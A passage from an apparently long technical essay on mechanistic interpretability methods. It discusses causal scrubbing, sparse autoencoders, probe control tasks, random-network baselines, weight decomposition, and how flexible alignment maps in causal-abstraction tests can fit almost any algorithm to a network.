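| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average error is 2 before and after the replacements, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. The replacements change the output half the time, but they improve it as often as they worsen it. Squared error would have exposed this mistake, since its average rises from 4 to 6. But any average can hide gains and losses that offset each other. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs and taking special care with networks that do badly on the task. If the original loss is 0, no replacement can lower it, so there are no gains to hide the losses.

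A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. In an example from the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, a model has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute. On easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it says "I don't know" and scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard rounds, it averages 0.25 points a round. The false hypothesis is that the model knows the correct answer on hard rounds. This lets a researcher replace the model's output on a hard round with its output from an easy round where it guessed the hard round's correct answer. Half of the hard rounds now earn 10 points. Half of the easy rounds turn into "I don't know", but the average still rises to about 2.6. A researcher would probably notice such a large gain,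 but a smaller one could go unnoticed while making up for something the hypothesis had left out.

Shlegeris was not surprised that false hypotheses can pass. He regards causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and false hypotheses sometimes imply true predictions. He also suggested a stricter test. If a hypothesis implies that every replacement in a set is harmless, the researcher can pick the most damaging ones instead of choosing at random. In the adding example, always replacing the last entry with +1 raises the average error from 2 to 3, and the hypothesis fails. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would avoid their main examples of cancellation, but they expected the worst case to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. The stricter test would not help with the bracket network, where none of the swaps allowed by the hypothesis does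 any damage.

### Scoring against labels or against outputs

Another way to catch cancellation is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's outputs instead of the correct labels. In the adding example, the output changes by 0, 2, 2 and 0 in the four cases, an average of 1, whereas a true hypothesis would give 0.

Redwood Research preferred to score explanations against the labels because it often wanted to know why a network does well on average. A network's outputs can include random interference between features, which has little to do with why it succeeds. A score based on outputs would penalise an explanation for leaving out this interference and, for a randomly initialised network, would require an explanation of noise. In the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' post, a defender of this choice added that a researcher may only want to know whether the mechanism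 behind the good performance will carry over to new data, and that understanding the noise would not help with that.

A critic in the same discussion answered that if a hypothesis implies a change is harmless and the change alters the outputs, then the hypothesis is wrong about the network, regardless of the average loss. Something that looks like noise on one set of inputs could also matter on another. A network might have a rule for exceptions that hardly affects its test score but is crucial elsewhere, or leftover memorised answers that are harmless in testing but ruin its performance on new data. Another reader gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) on a test set where every label is 0. Over a full cycle, cos(x) has the same average squared error, although it is a very different function.

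The critic has the better argument when the goal is to find out what algorithm a network runs. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using correct answers to judge faithfulness applies here too, because those answers come from the task. The defence based on noise is reasonable when the goal is narrower, such as explaining an average score.

An average score can still hide large mismatches when a circuit is scored against the full model's outputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested three published circuits, which are parts of a network thought to carry out a task on their own. It compared each circuit's output probabilities with the full model's on a million pairs of inputs, using the second input of each pair to supply the activations outside the circuit. For all three circuits, the match was far worse in the worst cases than on average.

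### Counting the explanations that fit

An explanation that scores perfectly on every input may be only one of many that do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) counted these explanations for networks trained on Boolean functions, which take 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation.

The study used the two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it by saying which logical operation each unit performs. In one small network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. One source of ambiguity is that activations are not themselves 0s and 1s. For instance, a unit that adds two binary inputs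 gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It computes "or" if any value above 0.5 counts as a 1, and "and" if only values above 1.5 do, provided that the rest of the circuit can be interpreted to match.

The second strategy, used in causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's variables when a researcher intervenes on them. Using this strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit in different places in it. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. A network trained on images of handwritten digits had 3,209 circuits.

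These networks are tiny, and some of the interpretations may differ only in ways few people would care about. But larger models show signs of the same problem. Yavuz gave three language models questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. Two subsets that work separately could be redundant parts of one mechanism, so the result doesn't show that two different algorithms fit.

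*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how different but defensible choices by researchers affect the circuits they find. Mahale ran a standard circuit-finding tool on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of the thousands of combinations of published settings tried, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and was spread over many components. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depended on a few components in late layers. Among circuits of the same size, two analyses still disagreed 27% of the time about whether early, middle or late layers mattered most, but random circuits disagreed 38% of the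 time, so the circuits do carry some information about the model. Unlike the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, these circuits did not all fit perfectly, and some of the disagreement may come from poor circuits.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets people change its behaviour as they intend. If understanding requires a single explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than the ones all these candidates met. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework in which researchers support each explanation with several complementary kinds of evidence.

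The pragmatic view is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree about the cases that matter. Someone who only needs to know a network's answers on the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s can use any of the 85 circuits. But if one explanation places a language model's behaviour in the early layers and another places it in the late ones, anyone who wants to remove that behaviour would have to test both edits on inputs beyond those used to find the circuits.

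## Information a network contains and information it uses

In the earlier example, the network with weights 0 and 1 has a unit that copies *a*, although *a* has no effect on the network's output. Large networks can hold a lot of unused information like this. Activations are functions of the input, so if two properties of the inputs are correlated in the data, the activations usually show the same correlation, whether or not later layers use it. Someone who studies only the activations may end up describing the process that generated the data rather than the network.

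### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument in 2025 about methods that break up the activations of one layer at a time. They expected such methods to find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers a layer produces. These may be quite different from features of the model, which are the variables that the network's computation relies on.

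Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + 2y. In all the data, y equals x². One unit copies x and another copies y, so plotting the two activations against each other gives a parabola. None of the network's weights depend on this parabola, though it could be mistaken for a discovery about the network. Given the input (2, 7), which is off the curve, the network still computes 3x + 2y and outputs 20. Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size could learn to use, and many of them will show up in its activations. Fully understanding the activations could therefore be harder than understanding the network.

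The usual tool for breaking up activations is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where an encoder computes the amounts z₁, z₂, … from x, and most of them are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few items. On the parabola, an SAE could learn a separate item for each short stretch of the curve, such as one for inputs near (2, 4). Each item would respond to a coherent group of inputs, but none would correspond to a step in computing 3x + 2y.

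In another example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose the activations for a blue square are the sum of a direction for blue and a direction for square, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary containing blue, red, square and circle would match what the later layers read, but it needs two items to describe each object. A dictionary with one item per combination is the same size and just as accurate but needs only one item per object, so an SAE with four items will learn the combinations.

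Sparsity can also favour separate colours and textures over pairs. If each object had three colours and three textures at once, describing it would take nine colour-texture pairs but only six separate items. An SAE would then tend to learn the separate items, even if the later layers used the pairs. In both cases, the SAE tends to learn the sparser description, whether or not the later layers use it.

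A defender of SAEs might say that it is useful to know that a network represents red squares and red circles, and that the effect of "red" on later layers can be worked out from the effects of the two combinations. The Apollo researchers answered that one could say the same of the raw neurons, which describe the activations without any error. This defense still leaves the network's variables to be worked out from its later computation, which is what the dictionary was supposed to do.

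### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who used probes had already run into a related problem. If a probe predicts a variable accurately, the variable may be easy to read from the activations, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. To tell which, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

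| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of activations | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network cut to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well by memorising words. The control can also change which layer looks better. A weighted-sum probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

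The control task has a weakness. Its random tags depend on word identity, which the activations contain, so a high score may partly reflect the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests suggested it was the most selective.

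Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes designed around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

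Even a well-chosen control leaves open whether the network uses the variable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense pairs, so that tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed for tense using other sentences, half of them in the present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started out random, the two figures dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still better than guessing.

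In a simpler experiment, the networks predicted whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. They studied small networks that predate the widespread use of transformers, but the same could easily happen in a transformer, since the usual training loss doesn't penalise irrelevant information.

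### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If SAEs mostly find patterns in the data, they should find many interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they used a trained network but replaced each incoming token with fresh random noise, so that nothing in the input was consistent.

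They then sampled 100 dictionary items from each SAE. For each item, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the item, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts would also activate it. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess-playing networks in which trained networks clearly did better.

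A random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of amounts, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the corresponding directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few amounts in z are nonzero, so an SAE may be able to recover them after the layer as well as before it. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and experiments on toy data suggested that random networks may even make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect explains the results for Pythia.

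The trained and random networks did differ in how many kinds of tokens their SAE features responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The SAEs had apparently found something that training produced, but the average interpretability score did not reflect it.

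### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time, using some far more often than others. They gave each SAE the correct number of dictionary items and the correct sparsity. All four SAE designs reconstructed the data equally well, explaining about 71% of its variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, a difference that could not be seen from the reconstruction scores.

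Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. One version had a fixed dictionary of random directions. Another could adjust its directions, but only near their random starting points. A third had a random encoder, which largely determined what inputs each item responded to. The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The probing test measures how well a concept, such as the topic of a news story, can be recognised from the single most useful item. Guessing scores 0.50. The editing test measures whether swapping the values of selected items can change one fact and leave others alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

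| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison between baselines and the trained SAE as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability scores like those in Heap and colleagues' study. The first figure in each pair comes from a baseline that did well on that test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test, and the fixed random dictionary did much worse at editing. Its good probing score may be partly luck, because some of its 73,728 items are likely to correlate with any given concept.

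The SAE whose directions stay near their random start can also still learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction made of 0.8 times the starting one plus 0.6 times a meaningful one at right angles to it meets this condition, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful direction. Two random directions in this layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a meaningful direction, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

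Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing. Readers learn little from a score of 0.90 unless they know that a heavily restricted SAE gets 0.87.

### Geometry that random concepts share

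Some researchers look for meaning in how a model's directions are arranged. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* reported regular patterns in how Gemma represents related concepts. For example, the direction for "animal" was at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the kinds of animal formed the corners of a simple shape. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories made of unrelated words and found the same patterns. They also found the patterns after replacing the model's vectors for output tokens with random ones. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

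The method partly explains this result, because it first rescales the space to bring the token vectors closer to right angles with each other. In a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, the vectors could all have length 1 and be exactly at right angles. If a, b and c form a made-up group whose direction is the sum of their vectors, that direction is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The difference between a and b is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of these two vectors is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles, even though the group means nothing.

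A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly at right angles. But two random directions in n dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity that is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for this model's 2,048 dimensions. The simple shapes are also unsurprising, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that evidence about the model would have to come from an arrangement that random vectors do not show.

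### Testing directions by their effects

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by steering, which means changing the activations along that direction and observing the output. In the network that computes 3x + 2y, adding 2 to x and subtracting 3 from y moves the activations off the parabola but leaves the output unchanged, so the network evidently doesn't use that direction. Steering can therefore rule out some features that exist only in the data.

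Steering is less good at identifying the variables the network itself uses. Even if later layers read colour and shape separately, adding the "blue square" direction makes the network treat an object as bluer and squarer, as the label predicts. A direction that merely resembles the one the network uses will also have some effect. Korznikov and colleagues' editing test is a kind of steering, and the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values did as well on it as the trained SAE.

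The best direction for reading a feature may be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a network stores two features, p and q, by setting two activations to p + 10q and q. To read p, a probe subtracts ten times the second activation from the first, so it reads along the direction (1, −10). To change p alone, a researcher has to move the activations along (1, 0), which is about 84 degrees away. Steering along the probe's direction would also change q. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the directions for reading and changing a feature can be almost at right angles, although they must be close together if both vectors have lengths near 1.

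Another response is to train the dictionary on downstream effects. An end-to-end SAE learns to keep the network's final output the same when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. For the network that computes 3x + 2y, it would need to preserve only that total, not the rest of the parabola. Transcoders, which learn sparse substitutes for a network's MLPs, also take some of the computation into account. The Apollo researchers considered these methods an improvement but doubted that any solved the whole problem. For instance, a transcoder for a layer that only rotates the parabola could still divide the curve into stretches and learn how each one moves.

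### Decomposing weights instead of activations

The parabola appears in the activations but not in the weights, so a method that takes apart the weights might avoid the problem. Apollo Research was already working on this in 2025. The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

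W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along its v and writes a proportional amount along its u. A second network estimates which pieces are necessary for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces are necessary at a time and the others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

The condition about combinations guards against errors that cancel. If two pieces have opposite effects, removing both may leave the output unchanged even though removing either one would change it, so the method has to count both as necessary. An earlier method from 2025 tested random combinations. The new one also searches for the most damaging combination, much as Shlegeris suggested for causal scrubbing.

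Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 necessary for any one token. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about the loss the original model had after 8–12% of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces were also unsafe to remove. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such search, but the larger divergence shows that the stated condition holds only against fairly weak ones.

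Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the method with transcoders. Under the usual training for each, the weight pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This comparison favoured the weight pieces because their training targeted the network's final output, while the transcoders' training targeted each layer's activations. When both were trained on matching objectives, the advantage disappeared, although the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they had been trained on. In a further test, the researchers edited weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions, and the effect was roughly what their account of the pieces implied.

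Weights are also ambiguous, because a matrix can be written as a sum of pieces in many ways and the weights alone don't show what their inputs represent. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, therefore tie each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the activations, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is present. They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the pieces from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

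The difference is large, but this kind of test measures whether a piece responds to a coherent group of inputs, and Heap and colleagues found that SAE items from random networks can do that too. Cao and colleagues' features must also reconstruct the activations, so stretches of the parabola could reappear as separate pieces. Running the method on a network with random weights would help show how much of the 62% depends on what the network learned. Cao and colleagues also gathered more direct evidence by editing selected weight pieces and checking whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

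## When almost any algorithm can be mapped onto a network

To test whether a network implements an algorithm by intervening on it, researchers have to know where in the network the algorithm's variables are. A large network may spread one variable over thousands of activations, so researchers often search for it by computer. Given the algorithm, the search looks for a way of reading the activations that makes the network behave like the algorithm. If the search has few enough restrictions, it will succeed with almost any algorithm. Even fairly restricted searches have found variables that the network does not appear to use.

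### Swapping values in an algorithm and in a network

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. For two circles followed by a square and a triangle, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. Psychologists use tasks like this to study abstract reasoning. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at this one, while pigeons and some other species have not. Anyone who knew the task could propose an algorithm that compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree.

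An interchange intervention tests this algorithm with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but replaces one variable with its value on the source. Suppose the base is circle, circle, square, triangle and the source is star, heart, moon, moon. The correct answer is no for both. If the variable for whether the first pair matches takes its value from the source, the algorithm now has two pairs that don't match, so it outputs yes. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether the network also outputs yes.

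An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on its variables has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. In practice, researchers test only values that some input produces, by swapping in the value from one input while the network runs on another. They report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Some of these swaps should change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should be harmless.

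Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which the variables are easy to find. Each object is a 0 or a 1, and the four units in the first layer compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The other two units do the same for the second pair, and the later layers compute whether the two results agree. On the base (1, 1, 0, 1), the first layer gives 0, 0, 0, 1, and the network outputs no. On the source (1, 0, 0, 0), the first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 0. Copying the values of the first two units from the source to the base gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

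### Searching for the variables

Trained networks rarely have separate units for each variable. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. The name is unrelated to AI alignment. The researcher swaps some of the new numbers, converts the list back into activations, and runs the rest of the network.

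Suppose a network stores a variable in the sum of two activations. The activations are 3 and 1 on the base, and 0 and 2 on the source. The map rewrites each pair as a sum and a difference, giving 4 and 2 for the base, and 2 and −2 for the source. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, which converts back to activations of 2 and 0. The swap changes one variable by changing both activations. Apart from scale, this map is a rotation with a reflection, and the original version of the method uses maps of this type.

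The search trains the map while keeping the network's weights fixed. It makes many swaps and adjusts the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps not used in training. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on hierarchical equality, no sets of units corresponded to the two comparisons, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal them.

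This training changes what a high score means. In the earlier addition example, getting 75 for 47 + 38 after replacing the carry would be good evidence that the network carries, because nobody had adjusted anything to produce that answer. An alignment map has been trained to produce 75, so its success is evidence of carrying only to the extent that the same kind of map would have failed on a network that doesn't carry.

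### Maps that supply the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows how a map can succeed for the wrong reason. One unit, d₁, is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. Another, d₂, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies d₂. The circuit has no unit for the second pair, and its output does not depend on d₁.

Now take a map that keeps d₁ but replaces d₂ with a number, b, which is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. The final answer is 1 exactly when the two comparisons agree, so b always equals the missing second comparison. For circle, circle, square, triangle, d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0, so b is 0. Swapping in a first pair that doesn't match changes d₁ to 0 and leaves b at 0. Since b = 0 means d₁ and d₂ differ, converting back gives d₂ = 1, and the circuit answers yes. Every other swap works too, so the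 algorithm gets an IIA of 100% on a circuit that does not use its steps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
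3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable. For example, they proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, as long as the activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in principle for language models with large vocabularies, although other research suggests this rarely matters in practice.

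The proof builds a map that acts as a lookup table. Suppose each input has its own number, and the map rewrites a layer's activations on input 17 as (17, 17) and on input 42 as (42, 42). Each number in a pair identifies the whole input. Swapping the first number from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17), which no input produces. This pair identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the algorithm's output after the swap. If that output is yes, the map can assign (42, 17) to any unused activations that make the network output yes. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them, so every pair can have its own and the map stays invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

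A map of this kind would fit both quicksort and mergesort to the same sorting network. The network only needs to answer correctly without intervention and be able to produce every possible answer. The map supplies the algorithm's response to each swap of internal values.

### Fitting algorithms to random networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find one or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of maps, the most flexible of which were neural networks designed to be reversible.

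They first tested three algorithms on a small network that solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time.

| Algorithm | IIA with linear maps | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair, then check whether the results agree | Much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones | Nearly perfect in all three layers |
| Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step | Much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones | Nearly perfect in all three layers |
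| Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | About 50% | About 50% |

With linear maps, a researcher might conclude that the comparisons take place early in the network. That pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

The third algorithm also solves the task, so the theorem suggests that some map should fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% accuracy on those swaps. With 1,280,000 swaps, its accuracy stayed at or below 55% even on the training data, where chance alone would give 50% because the answers are yes or no. They think the map was too small to learn such a complicated function.

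Their measurements suggest why the map was so complicated. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart, 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the closest ones with different results were only about twice as far apart as those with the same results. The network had kept information about the first object but compressed it into tiny differences. The failure of a limited map can therefore reveal something about a network, even if an unlimited map would have succeeded.

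Networks with random weights are a harder test for the method because they have not learned any algorithm for the task. They also do not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. Even so, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on random versions of the small network.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. If the variable's value is replaced with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer to the example should change to "Kristi".

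Non-linear maps achieved near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task in training, but the maps also matched the algorithm to the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though with lower IIA than in the random ones. Random networks preserve much of the structure in their input, as Heap and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders also suggested. A flexible map can learn to compute the answer from that information even if the network cannot.

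For the largest model, the researchers also tracked the scores during training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible map had near-perfect IIA from the start. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, which the researchers find intuitive but could not justify formally. The linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

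A search restricted to linear maps could miss variables that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. But non-linear maps may find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between them the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe should be.

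### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find false variables, which the paper calls parasite features. This can happen whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs and another changes the output, because a linear map can join the two directions even if the network never does.

They illustrate this with an absurd rule of grammar, in which a verb is singular if its subject is masculine and plural if its subject is feminine. A competent English model would continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". If someone adds a unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but connects its output to nothing, the model's behaviour stays the same.

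Call this unit's activation g. Suppose another activation, n, controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is above 0 and "is" if it is below. For the man, g and n are −1 and −1, and for the woman they are 1 and −1. A linear map could keep g and replace n with

q = n − 2g.

For the man, g is −1 and q is 1. Swapping in the woman's value changes g to 1 and leaves q at 1. The map then converts back by computing n = q + 2g = 3, and the model writes "are". Only the map connects the subject's gender to the verb, although the swap appears to show that gender controls the verb.

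The multiplier, which is 2 here, has to be large enough for a swap between the two groups to change the verb, but small enough for a swap within a group to leave it alone. If g ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 among feminine subjects, a swap between two of them could raise n from −1 to 1 and wrongly produce "are". Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists if each group's spread along the separating direction is small enough relative to the distance between the groups and the distance to the point where the output changes. A rotation cannot multiply the effect this way. In the example, it could raise n by at most half the difference in g, bringing n only to 0. Rotations can still produce parasite features, but the groups have to be further apart.

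Real models already contain many directions that separate inputs by gender, topic and so on, so they do not need an added unit. Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activations and then applied a further linear step to two of the resulting numbers. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping "gender" with this map multiplied the odds of the verb form required by the absurd rule, relative to the other form, by about 17 at the best layer. A pure rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so pure rotations may find parasite features too.

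### The carry variable in two-digit addition

Finding the gender rule in a language model does little harm, because no one would propose it as an account of the model. A plausible hypothesis is more likely to mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. To test this, they could run the model on 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and swap in the value of the carry variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then answer 81.

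Rotations had failed to find a carry variable. The slightly more flexible map of Sutter and colleagues succeeded, but this is poor evidence that the model has such a variable, because a map of this kind would probably have succeeded even if the model had none. They also trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by amounts other than 10. For an amount of 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should produce 88. No sensible method of addition has a variable that does this, yet the maps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9.

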